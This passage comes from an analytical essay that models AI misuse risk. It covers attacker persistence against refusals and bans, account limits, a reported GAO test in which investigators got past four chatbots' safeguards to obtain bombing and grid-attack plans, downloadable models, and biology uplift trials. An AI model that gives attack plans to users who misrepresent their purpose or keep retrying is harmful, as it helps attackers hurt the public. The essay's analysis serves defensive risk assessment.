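The weakest assumption is that a fixed number of projects happen each year, spread evenly. Terrorism comes in waves. Righetti cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and suggests that media coverage could inspire imitators. People may also be more willing to start a project if they think it will work. For this reason, Righetti's scenario with a more capable AI system doubles the rate at which people with bachelor's degrees try to make a virus. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, likewise judged that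 AI-assisted planning would probably raise both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate, but did not say how large either increase would be.

Setting a to a high value only partly fixes this, because the model uses the same a with and without the AI system. In the earlier example, 100 projects led to 0.1 expected successes without the system and 0.2 with the safeguarded version, for an uplift of 0.1. If the system also attracts another 100 projects with the same mix of lengths, the expected number of successes with it rises to 0.4, and the true uplift is 0.3. A developer who sets a to 200 in both formulas wrongly counts the extra projects as ones that would have happened anyway. This raises the expected number without the system to 0.2, so the calculated uplift is only 0.2.

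Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, avoid this problem by letting every input change:

additional harm = (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attacks a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The first set of values applies with AI and the second without it. The formula is more flexible, but it requires six estimates, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to produce a usable limit for biological risk.

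The assumption that an AI system affects risk only by changing how long a project takes is almost as hard to accept, because the system might also make a successful attack worse. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI that already helps with laboratory work and planning also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to about 52,000, mainly because Righetti raises the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The uplift model holds D fixed, so it would leave out most of this increase.

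The model can also make the effect of AI look too large. If a and D stay the same and a system makes every project five times as likely to succeed, the modelled risk also rises fivefold. But forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak would only double. A developer who fed the results of such a trial directly into p_pre could therefore overstate the risk.

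Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to a system without safeguards, but in reality people would adapt. Someone whose requests keep failing might find some of the answers in a library or from another company's AI system, and ask the protected system only for the rest. The safeguards would then delay them less than the formula implies. The assumption can also make a safeguarded system look safer than no system, because the novice is assumed to spend weeks dealing with refusals when they could have made more progress without AI. A simple correction would be never to let p_post fall below p_none. Part of the safeguard test does err towards caution, because it lets the red team start with the easiest requests.

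A developer can more easily be conservative when assuming that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from more. The developer can set that number to the most that could be useful at any stage of the project. The paper's example uses three a day, which is reasonable if the novice spends most of the day on physical work.

The assumption that projects are independent matters less, because the formulas give expected damage rather than the chance of at least one success.

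### Harms that need only a few answers

The model is suitable only for harms that fit its remaining assumption, that no novice can succeed in less than two weeks. This is plausible for harms that require a long period of learning, trial and error, during which a person needs help repeatedly. The safeguards can then slow the person down at each request, a single lucky answer achieves little, and the developer has weeks to react to a new jailbreak.

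None of this holds if a person needs only one or two answers. A red team might take ten hours on average to get such an answer, but someone who gets it on the first try loses little time and may not need to come back. Fixing the safeguards within a month would also be too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take few requests, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

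The number of people matters again for quick harms. Suppose 10,000 people each want a single harmful answer, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting it and using it successfully. The expected number of successes is 10, compared with 0.25 from the five year-long projects in the earlier example. Each success may do far less damage, but the few persistent users no longer account for most of the successes.

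Cybercrime has a different pattern, in which a small group carries the risk by repeating short attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its estimates from the number of attacks each actor makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, and asks experts how AI would change these figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives an example with ten actors who each make 200 attacks a year. If 6.4% of attacks succeed and each success does $0.8 million of damage, the total is:

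10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks. If an actor makes the attacks one after another, each takes less than two days, so none would count as a misuse project in the uplift model. Removing one of the ten actors would prevent about 13 successful attacks a year. A safeguard that delayed all ten actors once, by seven weeks each, would prevent only about 17 in total, all in the first year.

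Automation further weakens the link between a user's patience and the risk they pose. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI systems carry out cyberattacks on their own at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the systems can do rather than on how many people want to use them. One person could then start thousands of attacks in an afternoon, so the time they were willing to spend would no longer limit the harm they could do.

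## One success for the attacker or one detection for the defender

The idea that persistence favours the attacker is older than AI. Its best-known wording, "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always", comes from the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, as quoted in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016). On 12 October 1984 the group tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, with a time bomb in the Grand Hotel in Brighton. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. The IRA claimed responsibility later that morning, according to TheJournal.ie.

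A target who survives each attack 95% of the time survives fourteen in a row 49% of the time, so the attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success.

Politicians use the same reasoning about terrorism and AI. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that US Senator Maggie Hassan said in November 2026 that, unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. "When, not if" is true of any event whose yearly chance stays above some fixed level, however low. At 20% a year the median wait is about three years, and at 1% it is 69 years. The phrase is therefore of little use for policy, which depends on how soon an attack is likely.

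The IRA's statement also leaves out what happened to the bomber. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts that the bomb lay hidden for 24 days before it went off, but that police work afterwards put the man who planted it in prison. He could not try again, although the IRA could send somebody else. The maxim fits an organisation that can replace its members much better than it fits a lone attacker who can be imprisoned.

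Computer security has its own version, the defender's dilemma. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) wrote that an intruder needs to break into only one machine on a company's network to compromise the whole organisation, because in most organisations access to one machine quickly leads to access to the others.

### Why refusals deter so little

The maxim seems to apply even better to AI systems than to bombs, because a failed bombing wastes months of work and may send the bomber to prison, while a refusal from a chatbot wastes a few seconds. A person can also automate the requests.

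If each try has a 1% chance of success and nothing happens to people who fail, it takes 459 tries to reach a 99% chance of at least one success. Someone typing one request a minute would need less than eight hours, and a program sending one a second would need less than eight minutes. If the developer improved its safeguards enough to cut the chance of success per try to 0.01%, the typist would need 32 days without sleep, but the program would still finish in 13 hours.

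Bejtlich (2009), in *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, argued that automated defences are the easiest for an intruder to penetrate, because the intruder can keep trying. A filter that judges each message separately treats the four-hundredth try like the first, whereas a human guard who has turned the same person away three times will be suspicious of the fourth visit. Bejtlich argued that prevention eventually fails, so an organisation needs people who detect the failures and respond to them.

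### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich countered this maxim with a second, which he called the intruder's dilemma. The defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding, and each additional machine the intruder enters adds more signs, so the chance of discovery rises. If each step has a 5% chance of giving the intruder away, twenty steps have a 64% chance. The formula is the same as before with the roles exchanged, because the intruder now has to avoid detection at every step.

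Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed this idea at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, where a security team was dealing with well-funded spies who kept coming back. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final aim, and called this a kill chain. An intruder has to get through every stage, and the defender can stop the intrusion at any of them. As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, each extra step lowers the chance of success. Contrary to conventional wisdom, Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

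Their argument about repetition matters more for AI. Intruders who return usually reuse something, because building everything afresh is expensive, and whatever they reuse helps the defender recognise them. In March 2009 the Lockheed Martin team faced three attempts in three weeks. The third exploited a software flaw that neither the team nor the software's maker knew about, and the maker took until May to fix it. The team still stopped the attempt, because the intruders had connected from the same internet address as in the second attempt and were trying to install the same program as in the first two. Similarly, an AI company could catch someone with a new way around its safeguards if that person paid with the same card as a user it had already banned.

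This case is limited evidence because Hutchins and colleagues chose one success from their own employer's records, and the defence would have been much weaker against intruders who changed everything between attempts. They also warn that analysts can end up applying these techniques to harmless activity. Wrongly banning one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users would shut out 12,000 innocent people each week, so a company can't simply ban everyone who looks slightly suspicious.

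In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, the security researcher Dan Guido (2014) disputed the defender's dilemma on other grounds, pointing out that attackers have limited resources too. They can't put equal effort into every possible way in, so they have to choose, and a defender who knows how they choose can make the choice harder. This argument applies less to someone who only has to retype a request, unless the company finds a way to attach serious consequences to failed attempts.

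AI companies can see more than the defenders Bejtlich had in mind. He noted that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which is often not much because other departments own the computers. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can record every attempt, but it still has to notice the harmful ones and decide how to respond.

### A race between success and a ban

The attacker's maxim leaves out the chance that a failed try ends the attacker's run, and the defender's leaves out the chance that the attacker succeeds before anybody notices. A simple model includes both. Each try succeeds with probability p, and after each failed try the company bans the account with probability d. The person keeps trying until they succeed or are banned.

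Let S be the chance that success comes first. The first try succeeds with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but the account survives, which puts the person back at the start with the same chance S as before. So:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p at 1% and d at 5%, S is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. If the person can open ten accounts, one after another, the project fails only if all ten fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

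The table keeps p at 1% and varies the chance of a ban.

| Chance of a ban after a failed try (d) | Average tries per account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 10% |

Without bans, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed if each attempt has any fixed chance of success above zero, so the IRA's maxim that an attacker only has to be lucky once fully applies. If every failure leads to a ban, each account gets only one try. For a person with one account, a safeguard that refuses 99% of harmful requests therefore allows anything from a 1% chance of success, if the first refusal brings a ban, to eventual certainty, if refusals never do.

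When p and d are both small, S is close to p/(p + d), so it depends on the ratio between them. If a developer makes its refusals ten times more reliable but also becomes ten times less likely to ban people who fail, S stays at 17%. A company could do this by accident if it had a crude filter that also flagged accounts and replaced it with better refusal training that flagged nobody.

Attackers can shift the ratio as well. A guarded request might be half as likely to succeed as a blunt one but a tenth as likely to lead to a ban. If that puts p and d both at 0.5%, S rises to 50%. Testers who look only for the requests most likely to succeed would miss this, so a developer needs to measure d for cautious users as well as careless ones.

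The model assumes that p is the same on every try and for everybody. Suppose instead that one person in ten has a 10% chance per try and the other nine have none, so the average is still 1%. The capable person succeeds before a ban 69% of the time, and the average over all ten people is about 7% instead of 17%. With ten accounts each, the average is 10% instead of 84%, because extra accounts don't help the nine who can never succeed. On the other hand, p may rise with practice. Testers can measure how success grows with repeated tries.

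### What a new account costs

A ban works only as well as the barrier to coming back. At 1% per try, a person fails 99 times on average before succeeding. If 5% of those failures lead to a ban, the person goes through about five bans. In general:

average number of bans before the first success = d(1 − p)/p

Multiplying this number of bans by the time and money needed to replace an account gives the total that bans add to each success. If a new account takes two minutes and a free email address, the bans add about ten minutes. If it takes a $20 payment from a card the company hasn't seen before, they add about $100 and the trouble of finding five cards. If getting past an identity check takes three days, they add about 15 days, and the estimates of persistence in the previous section suggest that delays that long make some people give up. Doubling the time and money needed for a new account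 therefore helps as much as doubling the chance of a ban, and it doesn't require the company to judge more users guilty.

An identity check that reliably limited each person to one account would do more. In the example, it would cut the chance of success from 84% to 17%. If people could still open ten accounts, the developer could get the same reduction only by lowering p from 1% to about 0.09%, making each try eleven times less likely to succeed, or by raising d from 5% to 54%. For harms that take a single answer, limiting accounts may therefore reduce risk as much as a large advance in refusal training, and it may be easier to achieve.

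In practice, no check is that strict, because people can borrow or steal identities. Checks also burden honest users, some of whom lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to hand them over. A company could reduce this burden by requesting documents only after a user asks about a serious harm.

A person with one account at each of several companies also gets several runs. Four companies that each gave a 17% chance would together give 52%. Companies can counter this by telling each other about the people they ban. In a threat report from September 2026, Anthropic described attempts at misuse that it had stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* found this encouraging, because in each case the company disrupted the activity, strengthened its defences and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where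 appropriate. Hutchins and colleagues recommended this kind of feedback. But a company can report only the cases it noticed, so even a long list of them can't be used to estimate d.

### Attacks that need several answers

Some harms require several answers, so one success is not enough for the attacker. An attacker with a single account who needs r separate successes gets them all with probability S to the power r. At 17% each, that is about 0.5% for three answers and about one in 7,500 for five.

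More accounts help a great deal here too, because a banned person keeps the answers already obtained. If we ignore the tries that fail without consequences, each remaining event is either a success, with chance S, or a ban, with chance 1 − S. Someone with m accounts succeeds if r successes come before the m-th ban. This happens exactly when at least r of the first r + m − 1 events are successes, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

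| Answers needed (r) | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 56 million | 0.04% |

Using ten accounts instead of one multiplies the person's chance of success by five if they need one answer, and by about 70 if they need three. Limits on accounts therefore reduce the chance of success by a larger proportion for projects that need several answers.

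This assumes that each answer is as hard to get as the first. But a universal jailbreak that gets the first answer also works for the rest, so the chance of getting ten answers with ten accounts could rise from 0.04% to about 84%.

But reusing the jailbreak gives the company more chances to detect it. The model so far assumes that the company never notices a successful try, which overstates the attacker's chances, since monitoring can detect harmful answers after the system has given them. Suppose that the jailbreak always works, but each use has a 5% chance of alerting the company, which then fixes it for all accounts. The attacker would get ten answers 63% of the time. A project that needs 90 answers, like the one in the earlier example of the uplift model, would get them all only about 1% of the time. The intruder's dilemma therefore makes such projects much less likely to succeed, but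 it does little to prevent harms that need only one answer.

Late detection can still be useful when an attacker needs only one answer, because the attacker usually has to act on it to cause harm. A company that finds the conversation the next day has failed to protect its system, but it may be able to alert the police before anyone gets hurt.

### The GAO tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and then tried to get usable plans from it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, describes the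 tests.

All four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check whether the plans were viable. Some details were wrong. Mascaro reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another did not account for high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets.

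These tests are some of the best evidence for the attacker's maxim. Bejtlich's reversal means only that one detection is enough to start a response, and here the safeguards repeatedly detected something without stopping the project. If a refusal has no further consequence, the user can simply try again, and a suspension that the user can get around only adds a delay.

Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, though. If the tests were draws from the same population of testers, tasks and systems, four successes would be strong evidence against a success rate below 47%, since a rate of 47% would produce four successes only 5% of the time. But ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. By the same standard, one success in one test is evidence only against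 rates below 5% for that platform. GAO also kept secret which platform produced which result, so readers can't use the tests to rank the four companies.

This rate is also per project, and it is compatible with a very low rate per try. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester made one try a minute for 12 hours, or 720 tries, and was never banned. A system that refused 99.8% of them would still give the tester a 76% chance of at least one success, and all four testers would succeed 34% of the time. A company could truthfully report that its system refuses almost every harmful request and still fail a test like GAO's. To estimate p and d from such a test, one would need to know how many tries the investigators made and how many accounts they lost, and neither can be worked out from the 12-hour limit alone.

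It is also unclear how well the investigators represent real attackers. They had time, expert advice and no fear of arrest, while a real attacker might stop at the first suspension for fear that the police would come next. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But it describes the ways around the safeguards as common, so the investigators' success doesn't seem to have depended on rare technical skill.

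The companies largely replied that they keep improving their products. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. These replies have some merit, since results from the spring are weak evidence about the models people use in December. But the companies did not address whether someone who fails one day can try again the next.

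According to GAO, the information in the plans wasn't new, but the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. That would mostly have saved time for an attacker who would have done the work anyway, but it could have been a much bigger help to one who would otherwise have given up.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

The discussion of bans so far assumes that a company sees the tries. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a person who runs one at home sends no requests to any provider. In that case d is zero and S is 1, so a person with a 1% chance per try succeeds after an average of 100 tries, which take some computer time. Identity checks and account prices have no effect because there are no accounts.

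The defender's other advantages disappear too. Hutchins and colleagues' method relies on learning from failed attempts, which nobody observes here. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak can fix the system on its own servers within a day, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Those people can also alter the model so that it refuses less, which raises p.

Downloadable models therefore limit what companies can achieve by banning users from the systems they host. If a free model gives a would-be attacker nearly as much help with a particular harm, even a perfect ban mostly sends that person to the free model. A ban does more when the hosted system is far more useful for that harm, because the attacker loses the extra help. So the same company's safeguards could matter a great deal for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another, and they will matter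 less whenever a better model becomes available to download.

Someone with a downloaded model still has to obtain materials, practise and act, and may be noticed at any of those steps. The intruder's dilemma still applies, as do the other barriers outside the AI system, but detection then depends on suppliers, neighbours and the police.

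## The case that counting harmful answers overstates the harm

Multiplying the rate of harmful answers by the number of requests gives the number of harmful answers. Sceptics about misuse risk argue that this is the wrong thing to count, because someone who gets instructions for a poison from a chatbot has not yet poisoned anybody. They would instead count completed attacks, which may be thousands of times fewer.

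Sceptics would reduce the count of harmful answers for three reasons. Some people who receive one, such as novelists, students and the curious, mean no harm. Others do mean harm but could have found the same information without the AI system. Still others fail later because they lack skill or materials, or because somebody notices what they are doing.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue mostly that harmful information is already available and that using it to cause harm is difficult. For example, they write that information about creating pathogens is easy to find online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory without becoming infected, and spreading the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National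 Laboratory, also starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

The size of the discounts depends on the weapon. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, asks how much lack of knowledge is the limiting factor and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. In one experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. Nuclear material is much harder to get than a design, so a chatbot that explained the design would add little. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the starting materials are readily available but the laboratory techniques can be difficult, so good advice might help more.

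### From 10,000 answers to a tenth of an attack

Suppose that an AI system gives 10,000 harmful answers in a year, each to a different person. The shares in this table are invented.

| Group | Share of the group above | People |
|---|---|---|
| Received a harmful answer | – | 10,000 |
| Intend harm | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Could not have found the information elsewhere | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Complete an attack | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

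The answers cause 0.1 attacks a year on average, or one every ten years. If any one of the three discounts is ten times too strong, the expected number rises to one a year. If all three are, it rises to 100 a year.

Someone who uses these discounts therefore has to consider how wrong they might be. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the figure is 0.1 attacks a year, but allows a 10% chance that it is 100 times higher. The sceptic should then expect about 1.1 attacks a year (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10), with nearly all of that total coming from the less likely case.

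The availability discount differs from the other two because people who could have found the information elsewhere may still attack. If each of the 100 people who intend harm has a 1% chance of completing an attack, we should expect an average of one attack a year, with the AI system responsible for a tenth of these attacks. The uplift model includes the same correction.

Multiplying the shares is also valid only if each share describes the people left in the row above. This is hard to judge because someone competent in a laboratory is probably also good at finding scientific information. If everyone able to complete an attack could have managed without the chatbot, its answers would cause no attacks, even if one in ten of the people who intend harm depended on it for information. The additional risk comes from people who can carry out an attack with the chatbot's help but not without it.

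Assuming one answer per person can also make the total too high. If an attack requires 90 answers, 10,000 answers are enough for at most 111 attacks, even if every recipient is malicious and competent.

### Possible, useful and actually used

Sceptics also object to treating a successful test as evidence of likely misuse. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages. Testers first find out whether anyone can use the system for that purpose even once (plausibility). Researchers then measure how well, reliably and cheaply it does the job compared with other tools (performance). Finally, investigators look for people who are actually using it that way (observed use).

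Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it didn't test whether the chatbot was better than a search engine, so it was only evidence that the risk was plausible. Goldstein and Sastry thought it premature to draw conclusions about the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree with the sceptics and argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. However, their examples don't establish how many users would succeed with that guidance.

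To assess observed use, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it. In their hypothetical example, analysts expect terrorists to ask a chatbot about chemicals, but the terrorists use it to plan the logistics of an attack. Something similar may have happened since. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, mentions a New York Times report that members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl thinks a good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much, so the availability discount would apply here too.

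But few safety tests would count advice about motorcycles as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email looks like any other, and the model that writes it has no information about what the link leads to. A count of harmful answers therefore includes many that lead to no attack, but it also leaves out harmless-looking answers that do lead to one, so for phishing it could easily be too low.

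### Defence outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces. A model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, whereas email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological and chemical weapons, Rescorla recommends restricting materials, detecting attempts to buy them, screening orders for dangerous synthetic agents, and police and intelligence work. Rescorla argues that safeguards in the model are an impractical way to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can switch to a model they have downloaded.

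In the earlier example, people who intended harm carried out an average of one attack a year, and the AI system accounted for a tenth of that. Perfect safeguards on the system would prevent 0.1 attacks a year. Controls on materials that stopped half of all attackers would prevent 0.5, because they would also stop people who had learned from books. If nobody could have found the information elsewhere, perfect safeguards would prevent one attack a year and the controls would still prevent only 0.5. The case for downstream controls therefore depends heavily on the availability discount.

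Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. They also admit that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, everybody now has to be more careful about trusting realistic photographs and videos. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in safeguards, and Rescorla calls them modestly effective for models that companies host. The disagreement is mostly about which defences deserve the most effort.

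### Where the discounts are weakest

The intent discount is much weaker for people who persist. Suppose that one in 100 people who make a harmful request means harm. The other 99 give up after one refusal, but the person who means harm tries 50 times. That person makes 50 of the 149 tries and, if every try has the same small chance of success, can expect to get about a third of the harmful answers. Using one third instead of one in 100 in the table raises the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to about 3.4 a year, if the answers still go to different people. Safeguards that discourage casual users can therefore reduce the number of harmful answers while making the remaining answers more dangerous on average.

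The discounts also have to be far stronger to dismiss attacks that would kill more people. At a rate of 0.1 attacks a year, an attack that would kill ten people means one expected death a year. If the attack would instead start an epidemic that killed 2.5 million, the figure Righetti assumed, the same rate means 250,000 expected deaths a year.

For some harms, the AI system can do more of the work itself. Rescorla writes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. A user has much less left to get wrong when a model can find and exploit a weakness in a hospital's network than when it only explains how hacking works. Rescorla also expects automated laboratories to make AI's biological capabilities more powerful.

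### Evidence from recent models

Some people have received dangerous answers outside tests. Pearl describes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and that experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users, and Pearl mentions no attack that followed. This fits the sceptics' view, but it is weak evidence about the size of the discounts. In the example, one in 10,000 recipients carries out an attack, including those who didn't need the chatbot. Suppose 300 people received accurate answers. If recipients attacked ten times as often as in the example, the chance of no attack would still be 74%, and if they attacked a hundred times as often, it would be 5%.

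*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides better evidence against a strong availability discount. It compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The answers may all have been online, but most of the novices without AI did not find them or could not work them out. The novices with AI still got most of the tasks wrong, though, and answering questions is only part of an attack.

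The strongest support for the completion discount comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 5.2% of those with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. The completion rates are limited evidence, though, because they represent only about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. The novices with AI also got further through the procedures, though they did not finish more often.

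A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models were part of the problem because they had often given wrong advice. It examined one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them by hand. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, although 56 had seemed to choose correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the success rate at the manual step could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Clumsy laboratory work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The analysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

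Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. If they are right, the completion discount is smaller for people patient enough to learn those skills.

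Even so, the overall risk might rise by much less than laboratory skill does. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only double the chance of a major outbreak. They thought a tenfold rise in novices' success rate, from 5% to 50%, would raise that chance about fourfold. Motive, planning and release would presumably still be obstacles.

AI companies no longer rely on novices failing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put three new models in the company's High category for biological and chemical risk. Fortune (2025) explains that a model in this category can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use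 known weapons. These are decisions about how much protection a model needs, so they are weaker evidence than a new laboratory trial would be, but they show that the developers consider novices' failure too uncertain to depend on.

The discount is even weaker for trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the five worrying biology cases Anthropic described in September involved scientists. Such people may already have a laboratory and the skill to use it, so whether their conversations were dangerous depends mostly on their intent.

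## What happens when users' chances are not independent

People who misuse AI systems often use the same model, read the same forums and copy the same tactics, so one event can change thousands of people's chances on the same day. If each person's overall chance stays the same, this dependence does not change the expected number of successes. But it can greatly change the chance of at least one success and how far the number in a given year differs from its average.

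If a million users each make one attempt a year, with an average chance of success of one in a million, the expected number of successes is one a year. If the users have equal chances and act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is 63%. With unequal chances or linked outcomes, that chance can be anywhere from almost zero to 100%, even though the expected number is still one.

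### Known differences between users

Suppose that users differ but still act independently, and that their chances have a fixed average p. At least one success is then as likely as with equal chances, or more likely:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^N

If two users each have chance p of succeeding, they both fail with probability (1 − p)². If one user's chance rises by d and the other's falls by d, they both fail with probability (1 − p − d)(1 − p + d), which equals (1 − p)² − d². Moving the two chances apart therefore makes it less likely that both fail. This is true of any two of the million users, so for a given average, the chance that everybody fails is highest when all the chances are equal.

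| Who has a chance of success | Chance each | Variance of the count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 users | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 users | 0.1% | 0.999 | 63.2% |
| 10 users | 10% | 0.9 | 65.1% |
| 2 users | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 user | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The variance, a measure of spread, falls down the table. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the formula:

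variance = Np(1 − p) − [(p₁ − p)² + … + (p_N − p)²]

The more the chances differ from their average, the more the formula subtracts. A person who always succeeds or always fails adds no randomness. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that the number of successes is most spread out when all the chances are equal, as *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) recounts. Known differences between independent users therefore reduce the chance of a year with no successes and of a year with very many.

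The table also gives an idea of when these differences matter. Tang and Tang review a theorem showing that the usual approximation, which gives the 63% figure, is accurate when the sum of the squared chances is much smaller than the sum of the chances. With 1,000 users at 0.1% each, those sums are 0.001 and 1, and the approximation is almost perfect. With two users at 50% each, the sums are 0.5 and 1, and the approximation is 12 percentage points too low.

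### Chances that stay with a person

Usually nobody knows how many users are dangerous, so we can treat each user's chance as a random draw, which might be high for a skilled chemist and zero for nearly everybody else. Each user's draw stays the same from month to month, because traits like the chemist's skill last.

Let q be one user's monthly chance. Over k months, the probability that this user succeeds at least once satisfies:

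1 − average of (1 − q)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − average of q)^k

This follows from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards, such as a parabola. The average height of several points on such a curve is at least the height of the curve at their average horizontal position. For k above 1, the curve (1 − q)^k bends upwards, so variation in q raises the average chance of failing every month. For a single month, the curve is a straight line, so variation in q has no effect on that average.

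Suppose a million users each try once a month for ten months, with an average chance of one in ten million per try. The expected number of successes over the ten months is 1 in every row of this table.

| Who can succeed | Monthly chance | At least one success in the first month | At least one in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| Each user with probability 1 in a million | 10% | 9.5% | 48% |
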